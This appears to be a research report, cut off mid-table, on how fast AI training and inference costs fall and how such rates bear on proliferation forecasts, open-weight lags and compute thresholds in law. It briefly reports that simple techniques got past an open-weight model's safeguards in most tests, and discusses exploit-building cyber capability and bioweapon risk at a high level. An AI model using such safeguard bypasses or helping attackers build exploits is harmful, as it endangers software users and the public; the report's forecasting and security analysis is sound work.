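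The prices of the other two models also suggest a pricing decision. OpenAI cut the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the most capable one, unchanged. Load balancing and faster kernels should help all three models, and the 15% gain came from improvements to Sol's draft model. Terra's price cut matches the 20% saving in serving costs, but Luna's is far larger. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Luna competes most directly with those models, so a lower margin is the most likely explanation for most of its 5× price cut. OpenAI has not published Luna's serving costs, and a large saving specific to Luna remains possible.

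The MIT method would attribute the whole cut to competition, whatever its cause, because Luna is a closed model and its price affects the trend for all models but not the open-weight trend. The competition factor therefore includes both thinner margins and any efficiency gains that closed-model companies make but open-weight hosts do not. If companies such as OpenAI have better serving software than the hosts of open models, the split understates algorithmic progress at those companies.

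The price cut also greatly affects the measured rate of decline. OpenAI states that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. At Luna's launch price, the figure would be 30%, a 3.3-fold fall.

The same problem affects Roodman and Bye's GPQA example, which compares o3 with Luna. They put Luna's cost at $0.0004 a question without specifying which price list they used. The number of tokens this would buy suggests they used the reduced prices. If a question and its four options take about 200 tokens, the input costs $0.00004 at the reduced price, leaving enough for about 300 output tokens, or a short calculation. At the launch price, the input would take half the money and the rest would buy only about 33 output tokens.

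The dates also fit the price cut better than Luna's launch. Roodman and Bye describe the fall as taking "just under 18 months" from 31 January 2025. The price cut came one day short of 18 months after that date, and Luna's launch came a little more than 17 months after it. Roodman and Bye published in late September, when the lower price had already taken effect.

Their example therefore almost certainly includes the cut. With o3's release in April 2025 as the starting point, OpenAI's price cut raised the measured decline from about 57× to about 170× a year, while the model and its score stayed the same.

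## Reconciling published rates that disagree

OpenAI's price cut changed one published rate by a factor of three, even though the model stayed the same. Most disagreements between published rates are larger, but a reader can often find their causes in the same way, by checking what each researcher measured and changing one thing at a time.

### Six questions to ask of any two rates

The first step in reconciling two published rates is to convert both to log points a year, because the parts of the gap between them add up in log points. The second is to answer six questions about each rate.

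1. What did the researcher hold fixed? It may be an arithmetic operation, a particular model, a benchmark score or nothing at all. Wording can mislead here. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the cost of running evaluations falls about 73× a year on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the MIT researchers behind *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Both can be right only if MIRI's figure is for a fixed score and MIT's is for whichever models people were testing at the time.
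2. Is the unit compute, tokens or completed tasks? A model can have cheap tokens and use a great many of them.
3. Whose price is it? A chip buyer, a company selling tokens and a customer with a discount all pay different prices.
4. Does the rate follow the cheapest option or a market average?
5. How old is the capability? Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score.
6. Which years does the rate cover, and for how long? Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a drop of more than 10× between April 2023 and March 2025. Someone who took that as the total over the period would get a little over 3× a year, but the slowest estimate behind the statement is 9× a year. The opposite mistake is to turn a few months' fall into an annual rate that nobody ever saw.

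If the answers for the two rates differ on only one question, that difference probably explains the gap. Usually they differ on several, and the best approach is to look for a third estimate that differs from one of the two rates on only one question.

The table gives the answers for the main published rates. The WeirdML row uses the slowest of the three fits in *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, the one best suited to forecasting costs. "List" means the seller's posted price.

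| Rate | Annual factor | Held fixed | Unit | Whose price | Cheapest or average | Age of capability | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips | 1.49× | One bit-operation per second | Compute | Chip buyers' | Average | Not relevant | 2023–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | Prediction loss | Training compute | No price | Average | Mixed | 2012–2023 |
| Scher | 57× (median 16×) | Index score | Training compute | No price | Least compute | New to 2½ years | 2023–2025 |
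| Zhu, same model | 1.07× | The model | Tokens | List | Average | Mixed | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | 1.67× | Estimated capability | Tokens | List | Average | Mixed | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 |
| OpenRouter average | About 8× | Nothing | Tokens | Customers' | Average | Mixed | Jan–Nov 2026 |
| Appenzeller | 10× | MMLU score | Tokens | List | Cheapest | New to 3 years | 2021–2024 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 9× to 900× | Benchmark score | Tokens | List | Cheapest | New to 3 years | 2021–2025 |
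| *The Price of Progress* | 5.3× (GPQA), 11.7× (AIME) | Benchmark score | Benchmark run | List, cheapest host | Price-performance frontier | Mixed | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 |
| Roodman | 13× | Benchmark score | Question | List | Cheapest | New to over 2 years | 2023–2026 |
| WeirdML | 33× | Accuracy | Coding task | List | Cheapest | New to 2 years | 2023–2025 |
| *The Price of Progress*, best model | Rises 3× to 18× | Being the best model | Benchmark run | List, cheapest host | Best model | New | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 |

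The two cases below suggest that the age of the capability and the length of the period explain more of the disagreement than the fourth question does, even though all the rates below 3× are averages and almost all of those at 10× or more follow the cheapest model or the least compute.

### Epoch AI's 9× to 900× against MIT's 5× to 10×

The slowest of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, 9× a year, is within the MIT study's 90% confidence interval for GPQA, which runs from 2.4× to 11.5×. The top of Epoch AI's range still needs explaining.

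The MIT researchers give three reasons for their lower figure. They measured the cost of a whole benchmark run instead of the cost per token, so their figure includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They covered a later period, April 2024 to November 2025, and prices may have changed unusually fast earlier, when the technology was new. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

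The later period does not explain why the published rates disagree. Epoch AI fitted price lines to 21 combinations of benchmark and score, which give an annual rate for each combination. These rates can be grouped by when a model first reached the score.

| First model to reach the score | Lines | Range of annual factors | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2023 | 11 | 9× to 76× | 16× |
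| November 2023 | 5 | 36× to 250× | 160× |
| May to June 2024 | 5 | 180× to 870× | 700× |

The fastest declines started in mid-2024, within the MIT study's period. If the period were the only difference, the MIT rate should have been higher than Epoch AI's.

The number of models on each line and the length of the line matter more. The five lines that start in mid-2024 have four or five models each and last seven to nine months, while the eleven oldest last 16 to 34 months. Short lines can produce very high annual rates. In the MIT study, for example, a model costing $0.10 did about as well on AIME as a $1.00 model had done three months earlier. That tenfold drop would compound to 10,000× over a year, but the study's fitted rate for AIME is 11.7×.

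The 870× line, for a GPQA score of 53%, shows roughly how much each difference contributes. In natural logs, its rate is 6.8 a year and the MIT study's GPQA rate of 5.3× is 1.7, a gap of 5.1.

- The price actually fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. If no cheaper model appeared before May 2025, 62× (4.1 log points) is the fall a buyer saw over the full year. Extrapolating seven months to twelve therefore accounts for 2.6 log points, or half of the gap.
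- The MIT rate of 5.3× averages over high and low scores, whereas Epoch AI estimated each score separately. In the MIT study's highest-scoring group, prices fell 31× a year (3.4 log points). Averaging over scores accounts for about 1.8 log points, or a third of the gap. The MIT researchers do not list this among their three reasons.
- That leaves the difference between 62× and 31×, which is 0.7 log points, or a seventh of the gap. Token counts may explain some of it, and so may differences in models and scores.

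The split is approximate because a score of 53% belongs in the MIT study's 40% to 60% group, where the study could not fit a good trend. The split uses the trend from the highest group instead.

Token counts probably explain little of the gap for this period, since none of Epoch AI's record-setters was a reasoning model. They matter more for the rest of the MIT study's period, when reasoning models became common.

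For most purposes, the published rates differ by much less than the gap between 5× and 900× suggests. Epoch AI's eleven longest-running lines have a median of 16×, and the MIT study's AIME estimate is 11.7×, with an interval that reaches 26×. About 10× is a reasonable single figure to take from the two studies for a score that is a year or two old.

### Epoch AI's 13× against Zhu's 1.7×

Zhu's revised rate of 1.67× a year (2.1× in the August version) equals 0.51 log points. Roodman's 13× equals 2.56, so the two differ by about 2.05 log points a year.

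Roodman follows the cheapest model at a fixed score, while Zhu averages over every benchmarked model on sale, but Zhu's data suggest that this difference explains at most about a sixth of the gap between their rates. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price fell 0.46 log points a year, slightly slower than the market-wide index. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 0.84 log points a year, or 2.3× a year, which would close 0.33 log points of the gap. Even that is uncertain, because only seven models were above the 75th percentile at the start, and the 0.84 ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on which plausible capability estimates Zhu uses.

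The age of the capability probably explains more. Zhu's two bars are levels that models on sale in January 2025 had already reached, and they stay in place for 18 months. Roodman's average includes scores that models had only just reached. TechSpot reports that the main GPQA series in Roodman's report requires a score of 81.25%, while the highest GPQA score that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 was 56%. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a score falls only 4.7× a year once the score is two years old. If Zhu's levels were about that old, the comparison would look like this:

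| Estimate | Log points a year | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, all benchmarked models | 0.51 | |
| Zhu, cheapest model above the 75th percentile | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Roodman and Bye, score two years old | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Roodman, average over all ages | 2.56 | 1.01 |

Age explains the last step, which is half of the gap. The middle step, about a third of the gap, compares the cheapest models for fairly old capabilities in both studies, so neither age nor the choice of the cheapest model explains it. The unexplained part would be larger if Zhu's levels were less than two years old.

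Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring price per token instead of per question. In Roodman and Bye's example of a 75% score on GPQA, the price of output tokens fell 33-fold, from $40 per million for o3 to $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna after its price cut. The money spent per question would have bought about 7,500 output tokens from o3 and about 330 from Luna, a further 22-fold fall that an index of token prices misses. According to Zhu, Roodman's method looks for the cheapest way to reach a score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it can pick a model that has learned to answer after very little thinking. Changes in token counts make the MIT study's decline slower than the decline in price per token, but make Roodman's faster in this example.

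The estimates also cover different periods. Zhu's index fell 0.81 log points between January and December 2025, a rate of 0.88 a year, but did not fall between January and July 2026, the last month in Zhu's main estimate. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, and the cost of solving FrontierMath problems also fell sharply in mid-2026. Roodman's report includes at least some of these later declines.

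The choice of models may matter even more. For the 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found a quality-adjusted fall of 1.94 log points a year before any weighting by use. That would close 70% of the gap, even though the sample is not limited to the cheapest model. The estimate also uses a different method and covers only 2025, so the 70% overlaps with the other explanations and should not be added to them. But it suggests that a market-wide index falls slowly partly because it includes many models that few people buy.

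Zhu's data are broadly in line with an OECD index, which Zhu reports fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is a 2.4× decline per year, at the top of Zhu's own range, although the index also covers models for media other than text.

About a third of the gap has several plausible causes, but none has been measured. Explaining it would require running both methods on the same models. Zhu's cost-per-task data cover 54 of the 578 monthly observations on Epoch AI's cost frontier, which is far too few for that comparison.

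### Why the best model costs more each year

The same MIT study that found a 5× to 10× annual fall in the cost of a fixed score also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3× to 18× a year on the same benchmarks. The trends differ because the first keeps the score fixed, while the second follows the best model available at each date, whose score keeps rising.

The MIT researchers illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which the price of inference falls 10×, but getting 1% more performance takes 100× more inference. The new record then costs 100 ÷ 10 = 10 times as much as the old one did, even though matching the old record now costs a tenth as much.

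Their GPQA regressions allow the same calculation with real data. The best models' scores rose by 1.00 in log-odds a year, and spending ten times as much on a run raised the log-odds by 0.57. At constant prices, a year's improvement would therefore have taken about 57 times as much spending (10^(1.00/0.57)). By the same regression, the cost of a fixed score fell about 16× a year. The cost of the best result should therefore have risen by 57 ÷ 16, or about 3.6× a year, near the low end of the range the researchers measured.

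The calculation works less well for the other two benchmarks. It gives a rise of 1.4× a year on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6× on AIME, both below the measured range. Only seven models set records on GPQA and five on each of the others, so the calculated and measured rates are both imprecise, and the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

The benchmarks also differ in how much of their progress came from spending more. On GPQA, the best models improved 48% faster than models at a constant cost, and the best score available under a fixed budget had levelled off. The gap was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved coding and mathematics without directly raising inference costs.

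A buyer who can wait benefits from both trends. Even at the low end of the two ranges, last year's best result now costs a fifth of its original price, while this year's best costs three times that original price, or about 15 times what last year's best costs now. Epoch AI makes a similar point in reply to Toby Ord, who had argued that more inference is a recurring cost because users pay for it each time. Epoch AI agrees that thinking longer is often the more efficient way to solve a task that a model can already solve, but it doubts that the burden lasts, because the cost of a given capability falls quickly.

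That reply works for someone with a fixed task, such as sorting invoices, but not for a user whose results depend on having a better model than a competitor, because that user's needs rise as frontier models improve. The MIT researchers worry that if frontier costs keep rising, access to the best models may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

Whether AI is getting cheaper, and how fast, therefore depends on what is being bought. For buyers willing to switch models, the cost of a result that models first achieved a year or two ago has fallen roughly 5× to 13× a year. Buyers who stayed with one model at its list price saved about 7% a year. Buyers who always used the best model paid several times more each year for the same set of questions, but got more of them right.

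## Choosing a rate for a proliferation forecast

Proliferation is the spread of a capability from the few organisations that had it first to many others. To predict when a small company or a criminal group will be able to do what only a leading AI developer can do today, a forecaster first has to decide how that actor would get the capability. It could train a model, download and run an open-weight model, or pay a company for access. Each route has its own obstacles, so each needs its own rate.

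| Route | What holds the actor back | What to forecast with |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Money, skills, data and chips | Catch-up rate multiplied by the chip rate |
| Run an open-weight model | Whether anyone has released one, and hardware to run it | Release lag, then the running cost of open-weight models |
| Buy access | The provider's rules | Fixed-score price, for customers the provider accepts |

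The forecast date is the earliest date at which an actor can get the model by any route. For example, a university that won't be able to afford to train a model until three years from now may be able to download it for free in six months.

### Training a model

Suppose that training a model with some capability costs $100 million today and that an actor can spend $1 million. The wait is:

> years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(annual factor for training cost)

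The annual factor for training cost is the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar multiplied by the yearly fall in the compute needed. In this example, the wait in years is ln 100, or 4.6, divided by the natural logarithm of that factor. If only chips improve, at Epoch AI's 1.49× a year, the divisor is 0.40 and the wait is about 11.5 years. The other rows of the table also include a published rate for the fall in compute needed. In order, they use Ho and colleagues' 2.7×, the median of the catch-up rates from Scher at MIRI, and the weighted mean of those rates.

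| Fall in compute needed | Fall in training cost | Years until $1 million | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49× a year | 11.5 | $30 million |
| 2.7× a year | 4.0× a year | 3.3 | $1.5 million |
| 16× a year | 24× a year | 1.5 | $7,400 |
| 60× a year | 89× a year | 1.0 | $140 |

Chip prices affect the wait less as the catch-up rate rises. If rents stay so high that a renter gains nothing from better chips, the wait grows from 3.3 to 4.6 years in the second row, but only from 1.5 to 1.7 years in the third.

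A catch-up rate is the right kind for this question, but forecasters cannot extrapolate the fast rates over several years. As the last column shows, they imply that a $100 million model could be trained for the price of a pair of shoes in three years, which nobody expects. The fast rates also fail a check against the past. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed had fallen 60× a year since March 2023, matching GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly a dollar's worth of chip time. That is implausible, because the nanochat project needs $73 to match GPT-2, a much weaker model.

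The early rate is fast partly because the first developer to reach a score often wastes compute, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4. The next developer can remove that waste, but this gain happens only once. Several of Scher's steepest trend lines also cover less than a year. Roodman and Bye found that the price of using a capability falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. Nobody has measured a similar slowdown for training compute, but there probably is one. If the compute needed fell 16× in the first year and 2.7× a year after that, the $100 million model would cost $1 million after about two years.

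Combining Scher's own forecast of 20× with the chip rate gives a wait of 1.4 years, and the low and high ends of the forecast's 80% interval give 4.2 and 0.8 years. The longer waits extrapolate a one-year forecast well beyond that year.

Two older cases measure the fall in dollars directly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8× a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, or 3.2× a year. Both rates include the effect of cheaper chips, so they are comparable to the 4.0× in the table, and they give waits of 3.5 and 4 years. They also date from before followers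 could train on the output of much stronger models. About two years is a reasonable central estimate for a follower that can train on such output, and three to four years for one that cannot.

### Why an inference price gives the wrong answer

Roodman and Bye's 13× a year is the wrong quantity to use in the same formula because it measures the fall in what customers pay to use models that somebody else has already trained. Using it would give a sensible-looking answer of 1.8 years.

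The costs of training and running a model can move separately. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, the cost of training a model like Luna did not change that day. The two costs can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that recent models had trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the 2022 scaling laws recommend for getting the lowest loss from a training budget. A developer who departs this far from the recommended ratio spends more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so some of the fall in inference prices comes from higher spending on training.

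Multiplying the 13× by the chip rate would add a second mistake, since token prices already reflect cheaper chips.

### What the training cost leaves out

The $1 million in the example pays for one successful run by a skilled team. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer. A newcomer that started 60 times less efficient than the best developer would have to wait another 2.9 years if training costs fell 4.0× a year, or another 1.3 years at 24×. It would also have to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs.

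Much of what a newcomer needs to know is no longer public. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Better methods now spread mostly when researchers change jobs, when someone leaks them or when another team finds them independently.

Data may be an even larger obstacle, since Patel and Han traced most of the recent gain in pretraining to better text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its data recipe, so people who download these models can run them but cannot rebuild them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull further ahead by training their models continuously on user feedback. A newcomer without users could not do the same, however much it spent.

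The calculation also assumes that the actor can get the chips. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, $1 million rents about 500 H100s for a month. Most cloud companies would notice an order of that size, and they can refuse the customer. Export controls can block access altogether.

Finally, catch-up rates include followers that distilled a stronger model or trained on text it wrote. These methods only help if the actor can access a model that already has the capability. Otherwise, a rate from the frontier is a better guide. The Rosetta Stone paper's 6×, which excludes distilled models, gives a wait of 2.1 years.

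Most of these omissions make the cost curve overstate how easily newcomers can obtain a capability, but two have the opposite effect. A state or a competitor may steal a model's parameters instead of training its own model, and some worrying capabilities were never expensive. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. That much computing costs around $20 at late-2025 chip prices.

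### Why leaders still reach new capabilities first

Cheaper training helps everyone, including the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues show this with a simple model in which one function converts dollars into computing operations and another converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given level of performance takes less money, which they call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

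The model has three actors with constant budgets: a large company, a smaller one and an individual. The large company reaches each new capability first, followed by the smaller company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has moved on to something better, so it always stays ahead.

In the $100 million example, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget trails it by 3.3 years if training costs fall 4.0× a year and by 1.5 years if they fall 24×. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag but does not eliminate it. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate that large developers doubled their spending on training compute every two years. If leaders' budgets grew at that rate while training costs fell 4.0× a year, a follower with a fixed budget would fall another 2.4 months behind every year.

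A leading developer's advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company has no advantage left there. Similarly, if an attack works once a model is good enough, a better model adds little for the attacker, and the leader's advantage helps only if defenders can use it. Pilz and colleagues think defenders often can use it in cybersecurity but warn that biology may favour the attacker, because even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

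Their model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods and can use only the models they train themselves. They drop both assumptions later in the paper, and recent data suggest they should. Edwards and Emberson list Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7× a year, that elevenfold gap in compute should mean a lag of about two and a half years, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's ECI in under six months. Followers seem to get much more than an equal share of the gains, at least for capabilities that already exist.

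The claim that leaders get there first has held up better. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) from start to finish by itself. The paper, published five months after the announcement, reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the order of events is not in dispute. The capability spread because Z.ai paid to train a model and released its weights, long before training such a model became cheap.

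### The open-weight lag

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else needs to pay to train that model. The number to forecast is then the release lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown since because a lag counted to the present increases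 by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

In cybersecurity the lag seems to be about twice as long. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference is timing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was not available as an open model when Lee and Barry published. The choice of test probably matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, and open-weight developers may do this more.

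*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from AISI's own cyber tests. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Even so, both results suggest open models trail by more on long, unfamiliar work than on standard tests.

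Individual benchmarks can show no lag. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether they can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. Epoch AI's cyber index consists mostly of exploitation tests.

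Closed companies' release decisions also affect the lag. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company holds a model back for three months to make it safer, the measured lag shrinks by up to three months even though open models have not improved.

The lag between open and closed models shows no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. In that data, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year.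 This is another early rate that is a poor basis for extrapolation, and Mozilla itself writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

### From a lag to a date

A lag like Raschka's is the age of the closed models that an open model resembles. A forecaster usually wants to know instead how long an open model will take to match what a closed model can do today. That wait can't be shorter than the lag.

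Llama 3.1 405B shows the difference. Raschka puts it 71 days behind closed models at its release on 23 July 2024, counting from the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. That figure only requires Llama to have beaten the closed models released before GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using other benchmarks, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o itself until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

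Open models take longest to catch up after a sudden jump in frontier capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview's score 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Yet GLM-5.3 could already build complete exploits in September 2026. The forecast therefore depends on whether the concern is a model as good as Mythos Preview or one that can do the same kind of thing less reliably, which arrives sooner and is often enough for misuse.

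### Running the model

A released model is useful only to someone who can run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $22 an hour at October's transaction price. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. It needs at least 35 H100s, which means renting five such servers for about $110 an hour. A small company or a criminal group could afford these prices, but a hobbyist who wants to run the model all day could not. For people with only a home computer, the lag is longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

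Running costs are already low for some dangerous tasks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Price of Progress* puts the fixed-score rate of decline at 4.6× a year for open-weight models, which suits a forecast of this cost better than the 13× for all models. At that rate, an exploit would cost about $220 after a year. The saving would matter little to an attacker who can make money from a Firefox exploit, so the model's release date matters far more than the rate.

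Open models can also be cheaper than the closed models they match. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, the figures were $0.28 and $12.50. AISI used list prices for these calculations but ran the open models with other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

### Buying access

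Companies that sell access to a closed model choose their customers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a consortium of dozens of organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, but not with its rival OpenAI. A lower token price would not have given anyone else access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Governments can add their own conditions. In June 2026, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

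For customers the provider accepts, the fixed-score price is the right guide, and it has fallen about 13× a year. Tabarrok argues that open models are therefore less of a threat than they appear, since closed models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. This is a good argument about competition for ordinary customers, but it does not apply to an attacker whom Anthropic refuses to serve and who therefore cannot buy the cheaper tokens.

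Developers of open-weight models can set rules too, but only until they publish the weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for two weeks of safety evaluation and then released it under a licence that allows almost any use. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. AISI explains that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run on their own machines.

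In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts a black market in which hosts sell access to open-weight models without asking who the customer is, much as criminals already trade malware and stolen passwords. Such a host would need only the published weights and rented chips, and attackers could use the models without their own server or Anthropic's permission. If Saxe is right, a provider's restrictions keep a capability scarce only until an open-weight model comes close to matching it. A forecaster should estimate when that will happen from the lag between restricted and open-weight releases, not from price trends.

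## Choosing a rate for compute thresholds and chip controls

Regulators write numerical limits into law to decide which AI models, developers and chips a rule covers. These limits stay fixed while chips and training methods improve, so they gradually stop covering the models regulators had in mind. How quickly that happens depends on the limit's unit.

### What the laws measure

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the official text as of July 2026. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence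 Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same 10²⁶ threshold for New York's RAISE Act.

California and New York put extra duties on "large" developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators replaced that definition with California's revenue test.

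California also considered a dollar threshold in SB 1047, a bill that never became law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers would have calculated this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

| Limit | Example | What weakens it | Annual factor |
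|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU), 10²⁶ (California, New York) | Algorithmic progress | 2.7×, or a catch-up rate |
| Training cost | $100 million (SB 1047) | Algorithmic progress and cheaper chips | 4.0×, or a catch-up rate × 1.49 |
| Developer's revenue | $500 million (California, New York) | Neither | None |
| Chip speed | US export limits | Algorithmic progress and chip features that the limit leaves out | 2.7× or more |

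The 13× annual fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score is the wrong rate for all four, because none of them depends on what customers pay for tokens.

Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, so the rule covers more companies. They do not weaken the threshold, since a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train is equally capable whatever the chips cost. Algorithmic progress lets developers train equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become more burdensome while protecting less.

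Which training runs a dollar threshold covers also depends on chip rental prices. At October 2026's transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million if the chips run at 40% of peak speed, so SB 1047's dollar test would exclude almost no runs of that size today. If rents per unit of compute fell by a factor of 1.49 each year, a run of that size would drop below $100 million in about 1.6 years. A rent increase like last winter's 38% would instead push an $80 million run above $100 million without any change to the model.

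Neither kind of progress affects the revenue test, but the test applies only to developers that have already trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company with billions in revenue that trains its models just below that compute threshold is not a large frontier developer under either law, so the two tests together weaken as fast as the compute test does. Revenue is also a poor sign of danger in the case that worries proliferation researchers most, a small company that publishes a capable open-weight model. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

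### A 10²⁶ threshold after three years

The compute needed to match what a threshold originally bought is:

> matching compute = threshold ÷ (annual factor)^years

At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7× a year, three years of progress reduce the compute needed by 2.7³, or about 20×. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, but it would fall below the rule's threshold. At 16× a year, the median of Scher's catch-up rates, the reduction is about 4,100× and the matching model needs only 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

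| Annual factor | Matching compute after one year | After three years | Years until it falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
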